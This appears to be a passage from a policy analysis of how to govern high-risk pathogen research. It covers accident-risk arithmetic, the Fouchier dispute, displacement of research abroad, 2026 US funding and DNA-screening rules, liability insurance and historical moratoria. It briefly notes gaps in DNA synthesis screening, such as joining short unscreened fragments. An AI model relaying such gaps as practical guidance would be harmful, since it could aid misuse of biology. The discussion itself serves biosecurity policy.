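These problems are smallest for viruses that have stopped circulating in people, such as the 1957 influenza strain that went out in test kits by mistake, or the SARS virus of 2003. Governments could name these viruses, count the laboratories that hold them and require permission for any work, much as they do for rinderpest. A human case would then point strongly to a laboratory or a forgotten freezer, though a virus like SARS could also return from bats. Governments cannot inventory an enhanced bird flu that does not yet exist, so they would have to name the experiment in the rule instead.

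## How much an incomplete regime reduces the risk

A rule on the riskiest experiments could leave out several countries and still prevent a pandemic, because each laboratory adds its own share to the danger. The deaths to expect from accidents in a year are roughly

laboratories doing the work × yearly chance of an infection in each × chance that an infection starts a pandemic × deaths in a pandemic.

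Halving any one of these halves the expected deaths, as long as laboratories outside the regime carry on as before.

The same multiplication explains why fairly safe laboratories can still be a serious danger. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued that, under optimistic assumptions about accidents, even a moderately sized research programme would put many lives at risk.

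### Comparing a regime with the real alternative

An incomplete regime should be compared with the realistic alternative, which is the present patchwork of national rules. Sceptics who reject it because it can't cover everyone are comparing it with a perfect regime that nobody can have. The economist Harold Demsetz called this the "nirvana" approach in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He was criticising economists who saw that markets fell short of an ideal and concluded that governments should step in, without asking whether real governments would do better. He wanted people to compare arrangements that could actually exist. A regime that prevented one accidental pandemic in five would be better than the present rules, even though the other four still happened.

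A partial fix can also make things worse. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting more of the others may leave it worse off. If a city charges drivers to use a safe road, for example, some will switch to a dangerous one that is free. Strict rules in careful countries could likewise send experiments to careless ones. Their result means that the effects of partial measures have to be worked out case by case, not that such measures usually fail.

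### How much work can move before the benefit disappears

Displacement is the movement of restricted research to places where the restriction does not apply. Suppose a regime covers a share *c* of the risky work and cuts the risk of the work that stays by a share *e*. A share *d* of the covered work moves to places that are *k* times as risky. The total risk then falls by

*c*[*e*(1 − *d*) − *d*(*k* − 1)].

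Here *e*(1 − *d*) is the risk that the rules remove from the work that stays, and *d*(*k* − 1) is the risk that the move adds.

If a regime covers 60 per cent of the work, and a tenth of that moves to places twice as risky while the risk of the work that stays is halved, total risk falls by 0.6 × (0.45 − 0.10), or 21 per cent. Without displacement it would fall by 30 per cent. If the starting risk of an accidental pandemic were an illustrative 1 per cent a year, the 21 per cent cut would lower the chance of at least one in 50 years from 39 to 33 per cent.

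The benefit disappears when *d* reaches *e*/(*e* + *k* − 1), which is one third in this example. The table gives this break-even share for other cases.

| | New places 2 times as risky | 5 times as risky | 10 times as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules cut risk by 20%** | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| **Rules cut risk by 50%** | 33% | 11% | 5% |
| **Rules cut risk by 90%** | 47% | 18% | 9% |

Rules that burden researchers without making the work much safer are the most easily undone by projects moving elsewhere. If the rules cut the risk by a fifth and the alternative sites are ten times as dangerous, the regime increases the total risk once more than about one project in 50 moves. For a complete ban, the break-even share is 1/*k*, where *k* is how many times as dangerous the alternative sites are.

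The share of work that the regime covers doesn't affect the break-even point. Wider coverage increases the regime's effect, whether good or bad, although in practice each new member also leaves researchers one fewer place to work outside it.

Nobody has measured *k*. *What Follows from Lab Leak?*, an essay on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, guesses that 500 to 1,000 laboratories could make a virus capable of killing 20 million people, so restricted research may have plenty of places to go. But only about a dozen laboratories seem to do the riskiest work now.

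### Why two estimates differ by a factor of 40 million

The starting risk is even more uncertain than the effects of displacement. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, drew on the same American infection records as Shulman and put the chance of a pandemic from a new, transmissible influenza virus at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year. They then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of 7 billion people and kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected. This gave an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (They put the smallest such pandemic at 2 million deaths, but their own assumptions give about 17 million, which is also the figure that fits the expected toll.)

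The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, whose team at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had done one of the two disputed bird-flu studies, replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He calculated that somebody in his laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years, and called this risk negligible because the planet is only about 5 billion years old.

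The upper end of Fouchier's range is about 40 million times lower than the upper end of the other range. He reached his estimate by multiplying a series of safety factors. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed most of these factors in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
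| None of the reported American infections involved a virus, and only ten people use his laboratory | About 14 | Many infections go unreported, and people with access differ in how much they work there |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs prevent infections | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Staff are vaccinated | About 3 | The infection records already include many vaccinated workers |
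| Staff take antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The records partly reflect prompt treatment too |
| A vaccinated, treated worker gives off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more likely, if the drugs and vaccine work at all |
| Exposed staff go into quarantine | 100 | Somebody has to notice the exposure first |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic influenza | 2 | Researchers used ferrets because they expected the results to apply to people |

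The American records covered 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection, but that doesn't rule out a rate close to the 0.2 per cent a year that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. By a standard statistical rule, if nothing has happened in *n* years of observation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 0.15 per cent a year.

Multiplying the safety factors is an even bigger problem, because one mistake can defeat several precautions at once. In three accidents at the CDC in 2014, staff took dangerous material out of high containment, believing it was harmless. The people who received it had no reason to use airtight cabinets, take drugs or go into quarantine. If just one infection in 100 goes unnoticed, treatment and quarantine together cut the chance of spread by a factor of roughly 100, rather than the 10,000 Fouchier had assumed.

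Lipsitch and Inglesby add that when a calculated probability is tiny, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more. If there is one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier is wrong and the low end of their own range is right, the risk is at least one in 10 million a year. That is still small for a single laboratory, but more than 3,000 times his estimate.

Fouchier's argument about the virus itself is stronger. A virus adapted to ferrets may spread poorly in people, and the estimated 60 per cent death rate for bird flu may be far too high if doctors miss mild cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that the virus might be harmless but think this would also undermine the reason for making it. If only one in four ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter, but most of the viruses that health officials identified as threats from the ferret results would be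 harmless.

Fouchier's laboratory was probably much safer than an average level 3 laboratory, but his estimate of 33 billion years is not credible. Both sides also had a stake in the answer, since Fouchier did this research for a living and his critics were campaigning to pause it.

The NIH commissioned a later official assessment during the funding pause. According to DiEuliis and Giordano (2022), in *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World*, it found that strict American precautions would make a coronavirus leak quite unlikely, but warned that a virus that did escape could seed outbreaks abroad unless communities responded strongly. DiEuliis and Giordano think such results are less useful where safety standards differ from American ones.

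Fouchier's calculation is a strong argument for an international safety standard. On his figures, a laboratory without the special cabinets, vaccination, drugs and quarantine would be more than a million times as dangerous as his own in Rotterdam. He wanted the research to restart only in laboratories with comparable precautions. If he is right, closing his laboratory would prevent almost no harm, while moving even a little of its work to an ordinary laboratory would be harmful. Stopping the work in the best laboratories would also save many lives if his critics are right.

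### Whether the 2014 pause moved work to China

In 2016, during the American funding pause of 2014 to 2017, *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* warned that if the pause dragged on, important work might go undone or "simply move". Since COVID-19, people have often claimed that the pause sent coronavirus research to Wuhan.

American money paid for disputed research in China. In 2014 a branch of the NIH gave EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, a grant to study bat coronaviruses there. At a 2024 U.S. congressional hearing, a member of the House subcommittee on the pandemic said that EcoHealth had "outsourced" the laboratory work to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Documents that The Intercept (2022) obtained through a lawsuit show that EcoHealth oversaw an experiment that made coronaviruses more harmful and more transmissible. For the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Kim (2021)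 asked several scientists whether an experiment under the grant was high-risk gain-of-function research, and they disagreed.

The timing counts against displacement, because EcoHealth received the grant in May 2014, five months before the pause. Even Daily Torch (2021), a commentary site hostile to Fauci, concluded that the money was probably not a way around the pause. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, had been working with the Wuhan virologist Shi Zhengli since 2005. Chinese scientists also had their own programme. In May 2013 one team published experiments in which hybrids of bird flu and the 2009 pandemic virus spread through the air between guinea pigs, as The Scientist reported later that year.

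The Wuhan grant is better evidence of a gap in the pause. In 2016 NIH managers asked an internal committee whether the pause covered the proposed experiments. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, from the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes emails suggesting that officials decided it did not. The officials relied largely on EcoHealth's assurances and the institute's reputation. The researchers would therefore have gained nothing by moving to China, because American officials had already let the experiments go ahead with American money.

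This evidence doesn't rule out displacement. The pause affected only 18 of more than 250 NIH projects with influenza, SARS, MERS or coronaviruses in their titles, according to Lipsitch and Inglesby. It also lasted only three years, and setting up a high-containment laboratory abroad can take longer. A permanent ban would give researchers much more reason to leave. No study seems to have followed the paused projects to see whether anyone took them up elsewhere.

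A pause is less likely to push research into other countries if the people who do the work join it wherever they live. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both disputed bird-flu studies, agreed to stop trying to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for a year. The pause became harder to maintain as countries settled their own rules. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, three leading researchers called for work to resume when the conditions had been met "in some countries" and were close to being met in others.

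### When rules make people feel too safe

People may take more risks because a regime exists. According to Lipsitch and Inglesby, who cite the CDC's report on its accidental shipment of a dangerous influenza virus in 2014, the agency's scientists decided how to respond by asking what the select-agent rules required, when they should have asked whether there had been a safety breach. The NIH officials who let the Wuhan experiments go ahead also seem to have treated a laboratory's reputation as evidence about a particular experiment.

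Morse (2015) warns in *Pathogen Security* that locking up laboratory samples may create "a false sense of security", because many organisms on the American list also live in the wild, where somebody with some training could collect them. This concern is mainly about terrorism, but a government could make the same mistake about accidents if it regulated listed viruses and overlooked those not yet listed.

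False assurance would have to increase risk substantially to cancel the benefit of an effective regime. To offset the 21 per cent cut in total risk in the example above, either laboratories outside the regime, including those that took over displaced work, would have to become about 40 per cent more dangerous, or governments that trusted the new safety certificates would have to approve nearly 80 per cent more experiments in the laboratories that stayed in the regime.

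A regime with little effect has no such margin. If certification cuts the risk at covered laboratories by only 5 per cent, an increase of about 5 per cent in the number of experiments there cancels the benefit. This is a good reason to distrust certificates that laboratories can earn through paperwork alone.

### What American pathogen rules cost research

The best evidence on how much regulation hinders research comes from the American laws of 2001 and 2002 that tightened control of select agents. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) counts papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, and uses *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium the laws did not cover, as a control. Morse gives the study's figures for papers per million dollars of research funding.

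| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became more expensive, so the laws can't explain the whole increase. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost of research rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

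Even these adjusted figures probably overstate what the rules cost. Funding for biodefence rose steeply after the anthrax letters of 2001, and a small field may not be able to spend such an increase efficiently. Morse notes that the study did not account for changes in the type of research, the price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal experiments in high containment. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, so he has an interest in the answer, but these objections are reasonable.

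Researchers did lose time. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some told Elizabeth Casman, a co-author of Dias's, that their projects took twice as long because of the paperwork. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, needed about a month to get clearance for a level 4 laboratory in 1998. By 2010, newcomers needed six to nine months just to enter a level 3 laboratory for training. Hensley had also been waiting nine months for a sample of the virus that killed an American soldier in Afghanistan.

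The laws did not drive scientists out of the field overall. The yearly number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose, and more institutions took part in the research. New researchers arrived, although many did not stay. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93 per cent of investigators agreed that governments should regulate these organisms.

Much of the burden came from protecting samples against theft, and a regime aimed at accidents could avoid most of it. Laboratories had to record exact volumes even when staff moved a few drops between containers. For a virus that anyone can grow from a single vial, such records are expensive and protect hardly anyone.

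Stopping research does harm that doesn't appear in a budget. Imperiale and Casadevall (2014), in *Vagueness and Costs of the Pause on Gain-of-Function (GOF) Experiments on Pathogens*, objected that the pause covered attempts to adapt the MERS virus to rodents. Scientists needed infected rodents to test drugs and vaccines, and human viruses often become weaker as they adapt to other animals. Imperiale and Casadevall also feared that students would switch to other subjects and never return, and thought the pause could leave people more vulnerable to the next natural pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby, who defended the pause in an article published the same day, argued that the money and staff could go to safer influenza research, which might also produce unexpected discoveries. Their argument is reasonable for research funding as a whole, but moving the money would do little to help a student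 halfway through a thesis.

### When a partial regime does harm

A partial regime raises the risk of a pandemic if it pushes work to more dangerous places and this adds more risk than its rules remove. Suppose a regime covers 60 per cent of dangerous work, a tenth of the covered work moves to places where it is five times as dangerous, and the rules cut the risk from the rest of the covered work by only 20 per cent. The total risk then rises by 13 per cent. If the risk was 1 per cent a year to begin with, the chance of a pandemic over 50 years would be 43 per cent, compared with 39 per cent without the regime.

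This outcome is most likely when a few careful countries ban work that scientists elsewhere are able and eager to do. It is much less likely when a rule requires only a cheap precaution or a confidential accident report, since hardly anyone would move abroad to avoid one. Governments can also reduce *k* by improving safety in countries where the work might go, even if those countries never join.

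A regime that lowers the risk of a pandemic can still cause more deaths than it prevents if it holds up useful research. Whether it does depends heavily on the starting risk. Suppose an accidental pandemic would kill 10 million people. If the risk of one is 1 per cent a year, a regime that cuts it by 21 per cent saves an expected 21,000 lives a year, and the lost research would have to be very valuable to outweigh that. If the risk is one in 100,000 a year, the same regime saves an expected 21 lives a year, and delaying a good influenza vaccine by a few months could easily cause more deaths than that.

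The same calculation can put a dollar value on the regime. Marginal Revolution contrasts the tens of trillions of dollars that COVID-19 cost the world with the much smaller cost of better laboratories and monitoring. If an accidental pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the regime in the example would be worth up to $21 billion a year at a starting risk of 1 per cent, but only $21 million at one in 100,000. Divided among the world's 3,500 or so level 3 laboratories, $21 million would be only about $6,000 each, but it could pay for close supervision of the dozen that do the most dangerous work.

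## Partial measures that need no universal treaty

The dozen or so laboratories that do the most dangerous work rely on others for grants, materials and places to publish. Governments, funders and suppliers can therefore set their own conditions without waiting for a treaty. Each condition binds only the laboratories that need what the provider offers, but a laboratory that escapes one may still be subject to another.

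### The American ban on funding

In July 2026 the American government replaced its temporary suspension of the riskiest research with a standing refusal to pay for it. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", at home and abroad. An experiment falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

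- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it to resist treatment or escape detection
- making it hardier or better at spreading
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or rebuilding an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The experiment must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that hospitals can't cope with. Research that only might do all this can still get funding, but a new independent board must review it first. Applicants must show how they will change the experiment so that the ban doesn't apply.

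The policy also ends federal funding for life-sciences research in "countries of concern". For research in other foreign countries, the funding agency must be satisfied that oversight meets American standards.

Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If a funded experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years, and one scientist's violation may count against the whole institution.

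On paper, that is a strong deterrent. A university with $200 million a year in federal life-sciences grants would lose $1 billion over five years, so even a 1 per cent chance of the full penalty is an expected loss of $10 million. But officials may hesitate to shut down hundreds of unrelated projects because of one experiment. The penalties also cover failure to "recognize" dangerous research as well as failure to report it, so a scientist who notices the danger a month late would have a reason to keep quiet.

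The policy takes effect in stages. Infection Control Today gives a start date of mid-November 2026, which is consistent with agencies' 120-day deadline for issuing guidance to institutions, although another passage of the policy allows agencies 180 days for guidance of their own. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up internal review committees. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that research NIH paused in 2025 stays suspended until the guidance and the review board are in place.

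The ban doesn't apply to work that companies, charities or foreign governments pay for. A university that takes federal money has to report such work once a year, while an institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to supervise it. Stopping all of this research would take a new statute, according to both the policy and the law firm Jones Day (2026). A working group is considering the options.

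A second American proposal would narrow the gap for safety precautions, though not for the ban. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft biosafety policy for any institution that takes NIH money, whoever pays for the project. A company that takes no NIH money would remain outside it. The current NIH guidelines deal with altered or synthetic genetic material, so an unaltered natural virus can fall outside them. The draft would cover natural viruses as well. It would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

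### The case for and against the ban

In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson calls the July policy excellent. He argues that scientists have a duty to study natural viruses because these are already killing people, whereas an enhanced virus is a new danger that somebody chose to make. The ban does not affect research on natural viruses, which proved useful when Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship. Because of earlier work on the virus, scientists could tell the public that it does not spread easily between people.

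The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy defines its categories too broadly and will hamper the response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Unlike the ban, better facilities would also reduce accidents in ordinary projects, but they would still leave some chance of an escape.

The policy's wording worries people on both sides. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that its vagueness will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). However, ASPR, the health department office responsible for preparedness, describes the policy as a single, clear standard in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

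The policy's wording gives them grounds for this. Adapting a human virus to mice for vaccine testing changes which species it infects. Whether the ban applies then depends on someone's judgement of what the adapted virus could do to society. Under a footnote, officials should weigh the benefits for medicines and vaccines, yet the policy opens by ruling out some research "in any circumstance". Two reviewers could easily disagree about the same mouse experiment. The previous rules relied more on lists of organisms, which are easier to apply but miss any virus not yet listed.

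There is no evidence yet on whether the ban makes a pandemic less likely. The 2014 pause shows that withholding federal money can stop a project, but not whether someone else then pays for it. The foreign restrictions could have mixed effects. They keep American money out of poorly supervised laboratories, which makes displacement less likely, but a laboratory that can't get an American grant also has less reason to follow American rules.

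### A coalition of willing governments

The United States can set conditions alone because it pays for so much research, but most other governments would have to act together. In 2022 the biosecurity scholars Gregory Koblentz and Filippa Lentzos proposed a way to do so in Think Global Health, shortly before a review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention that they expected Russia to obstruct. Their "plan B" would keep the convention in place but start with the fewest willing governments that could make the most difference. The group would share information and agree on standards, then admit new members as it made progress.

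Koblentz and Lentzos want to begin by spreading ISO 35001, the voluntary standard for managing laboratory risks, through existing groups. The Global Health Security Agenda, which has more than 70 member countries, and a biosecurity group of more than 20 donors could pay for laboratories in poorer countries to adopt it. A network of a dozen level 4 laboratories in five countries could test it and write guidance for others. Regulators from 11 countries, who already meet to compare their methods, could then audit one another's laboratories.

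The standard suits this plan because it produces records that an outsider can check. But it doesn't prescribe particular precautions, so a certificate would show that a laboratory has a system for managing risk but not that a given experiment is safe. A coalition that wanted to prevent pandemics would have to add rules about the experiments themselves.

Even a small coalition could cover a large share of the work if it included the United States, which has nearly half of the world's known level 3 laboratories. Laboratories in China and Russia would remain outside unless their governments chose to join.

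The best evidence that such groups can last is the Australia Group, which Koblentz and Lentzos cite. Its members coordinate export controls on materials that could be used to make chemical or biological weapons. It has no treaty, but it has grown from 15 countries in 1985 to more than 40 now. Its history shows that an informal group can grow and raise its standards, but not how many weapons it prevented. The comparison is also limited because export controls don't require a government to open its own laboratories to foreign auditors.

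### What would draw other countries in

Poorer countries might join in return for money and training. Decroly and colleagues warn that these countries will suffer most from cuts to WHO's budget, so an offer to pay for equipment and maintenance may be more attractive now than it was in 2022.

Richer countries would need a different reason to join, such as access to grants and joint projects. Suppose that meeting the coalition's rules costs a laboratory $300,000 a year, and that each member country reserves research money for certified laboratories, worth an average of $25,000 a year to a newcomer. With five members, a laboratory would receive only $125,000 a year by joining and would stay out. With more than 12, it would receive more than it spent, and each new member would make joining more profitable for the next. A single large funder could have the same effect as a dozen small ones, which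 is another reason American participation matters.

Excluding outsiders from grants would add to the resentment that many poorer governments already feel about export controls, because they would see a closed group of rich laboratories as another way to exclude them. The coalition would therefore do better to offer help with certification first and restrict its grants later.

Some useful measures don't require every country to join. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* proposes a coalition against biological threats, with early detection as its first line of defence. Detecting an outbreak a few weeks sooner could allow members to limit the harm, even if the outbreak started in a country that refused every inspection.

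### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A scientist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. Before shipping, the company can compare the sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Suppliers built software for this in the years after researchers made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In 2009 leading suppliers formed a consortium with a common screening procedure (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*).

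Voluntary screening had serious gaps. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, a team led by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

The United States made screening a condition of federal funding on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that once the rule is in full force in October 2027, anyone who receives federal life-sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers will have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. They will also have to verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop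 synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside the laboratory, will not be allowed to run any job that approved software has not cleared. The penalties resemble those in the July policy, including up to five years without federal funding.

Esvelt welcomes the policy but points out that an attacker could order many pieces too short to require screening and join them together. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, adds that it covers only new benchtop machines, so the many already in laboratories could still be misused. 王 (2026) quotes both in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of the debate. NIST also has to do most of the work with no guarantee of enough money.

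The largest gap is again in privately funded work, because a company that takes no federal funds can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the screening duty to suppliers across the American market, and they have unusual support from the industry. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter for compulsory screening signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers, Nobel laureates and the heads of several AI companies. Suppliers that screen have a commercial reason to want a law, since they now compete with firms that save money by not screening.

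The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. In January 2026, the bill still needed approval from the European Parliament and EU member governments before it could become binding.

American rules may affect foreign suppliers sooner than foreign laws do. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to American universities will have to meet the American standard, and may find it simplest to screen all its orders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. The same pressure makes governments improve their airlines' safety, but it doesn't affect suppliers that sell only at home.

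The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva that NTI helped set up, tries to make screening cheap enough for such suppliers. It works on international standards and gives away screening software, the Common Mechanism, so a small company in a country with no screening law can check its orders without building its own system.

### How much partial screening would achieve

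Joshua Monrad and two colleagues at Sentinel Bio, which funds work of this kind, don't expect every supplier to take part. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets two targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90 per cent recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad and his colleagues also want to keep buyers from learning which suppliers might let an order through.

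Keeping secret which suppliers don't screen matters a great deal. Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen, and nine in ten of those would recognise a dangerous order. A buyer who places such an order with a supplier picked at random then has a 72 per cent chance of being detected. If the project takes three such orders from different suppliers, the chance that at least one of them notices is about 98 per cent. But a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can order only from them, which reduces the chance to zero.

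Screening does less to prevent accidents than to prevent deliberate misuse. A virologist at a well-known university will usually pass the customer check, and the laboratory can still have an accident. Screening also does not detect serial passage, since growing a virus in ferrets requires no synthetic DNA.

Oversight of companies that sell synthetic DNA could help most in enforcing a rule against rebuilding viruses that no longer circulate. Anyone making one from scratch needs long stretches of its genetic sequence, and the supplier would have a record of the order. Suppliers could also ask for proof of a biosafety approval before they ship certain sequences, which would cover private laboratories that no public funder controls.

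### Making laboratories pay for the risk

Funding bans and screening rules both require officials to decide in advance what is too dangerous. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested putting a price on the danger instead (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance*). Before starting a risky project, a laboratory would have to buy insurance against the harm an accident could do to other people.

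Insurance is meant to correct a failure of incentives. A scientist whose mistake killed five people would feel terrible and probably lose their career. If the mistake killed 500 million, Cotton-Barratt argues, the scientist could not feel 100 million times worse. A court also could not make a university pay more than it owns. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) argues that the usual methods of managing laboratory risk work well for local accidents but not for accidents on this scale.

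An insurer has far more to lose than a laboratory does, so it would want to know which precautions reduce the risk and would charge less to laboratories that took them. A lower premium would give researchers a reason to choose the safer of two equally good methods. Cotton-Barratt notes elsewhere that nothing at present makes them do so.

Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the fair price is

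chance of a pandemic × damage that the insurer must pay for.

No insurer could pay for a whole pandemic, so insurers would insist on a cap. Cotton-Barratt thinks that they might cover losses of tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, while a bad pandemic could cost trillions. The table shows the fair yearly premium for one laboratory if a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, using risk estimates from the dispute over bird-flu research.

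| Yearly chance of a pandemic | Price with no cap | Price with a $100 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Lipsitch and Inglesby, high) | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 0.01% (Lipsitch and Inglesby, low) | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 1 in 33 billion (Fouchier) | $300 | $3 |

With the cap, the laboratory pays for only 1 per cent of the harm it can expect to cause, which also weakens its incentive to be careful. For example, a precaution costing $20 million a year might halve a laboratory's 0.01 per cent risk. That would prevent $500 million in expected damage but cut the premium by only $5 million, so the laboratory would not buy it.

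A government could avoid the cap by charging a fee equal to the full expected damage, as a carbon tax does for pollution. The government would not have to pay out after a pandemic, and it could charge for risks that nobody could later trace to a particular laboratory. Insurance claims depend on proof of the source, and the origins of the 1977 influenza and of COVID-19 are both still in dispute, so an insurer could reasonably expect to contest most claims.

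The wide range of prices in the table is a problem for both versions. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, even the capped premium might exceed the cost of the research, so compulsory insurance would amount to a ban. At Fouchier's, the premium would be negligible. Insurers have a better reason than either side to get the price right, since they lose money if it is too low and customers if it is too high. But this incentive is weaker for rare events than for frequent ones such as car crashes, because an insurer could underprice pandemic risk and still make a profit every year for 50 years.

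Wiblin objected in the interview that charging scientists for the harm they might do, without paying them for the benefits, would discourage useful research. Cotton-Barratt replied that grants already reward the benefits. A funder could add the premium to the cost of a project and still pay for it if the expected results were good enough. A research council that received the fee could return it to science as grants for safer work. He also sees the present arrangement as a hidden subsidy, because the public would bear the losses from a disaster.

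Any government or large funder could require laboratories to carry insurance without waiting for others to do the same. The requirement would not cover state laboratories that insure themselves, and some projects might move to countries without it. No country seems to have tried it for pathogen research. American nuclear plants have had to carry insurance since the 1950s, and the law limits what their operators can owe. This shows that compulsory insurance against rare disasters can operate when liability is capped, but reactors are fewer than laboratories and easier to identify as the source of a release.

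### From Asilomar to the gene-edited babies

Scientists have sometimes paused research without a law, a fee or a funder's threat. In July 1974, a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg began a pause on some recombinant DNA research by asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses.

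At Asilomar, in February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. For riskier experiments, they wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They left a few experiments off limits for the time being. In 1976, NIH turned these ideas into guidelines and made following them a condition of funding. It now proposes to replace those guidelines.

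The pause delayed research by only about seven months, and by cooperating, scientists could return to work before legislators imposed stricter rules. They found it harder to comply once a valuable result was within reach. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the gene for rat insulin, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. Asilomar is also weak evidence that restraint prevents disasters, because most of the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared.

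A norm against editing human embryos for pregnancy failed to stop the first person determined to break it. An international summit had declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to go ahead without better evidence of safety and broad public agreement. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui, apparently expecting acclaim, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV.

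More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost immediately, his university dismissed him, and in 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison. A group of prominent researchers called for a worldwide moratorium, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Scientists' disapproval had not stopped him, but it helped bring about penalties that might deter others. No births from edited embryos have been confirmed outside his project. By 2025, however, American start-ups were openly raising money for research on editing embryos, so the norm against implanting them may soon be harder to uphold.

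He Jiankui had to reveal the babies to get credit, and the harm fell on identifiable children. A scientist who enhances a virus for pandemic research also wants credit, but the virus has been in the laboratory for months by the time the paper appears.

### Mirror life, and whether restraint has to be cheap

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might not be able to attack it either. The scientists thought making one would take at least ten years. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe.

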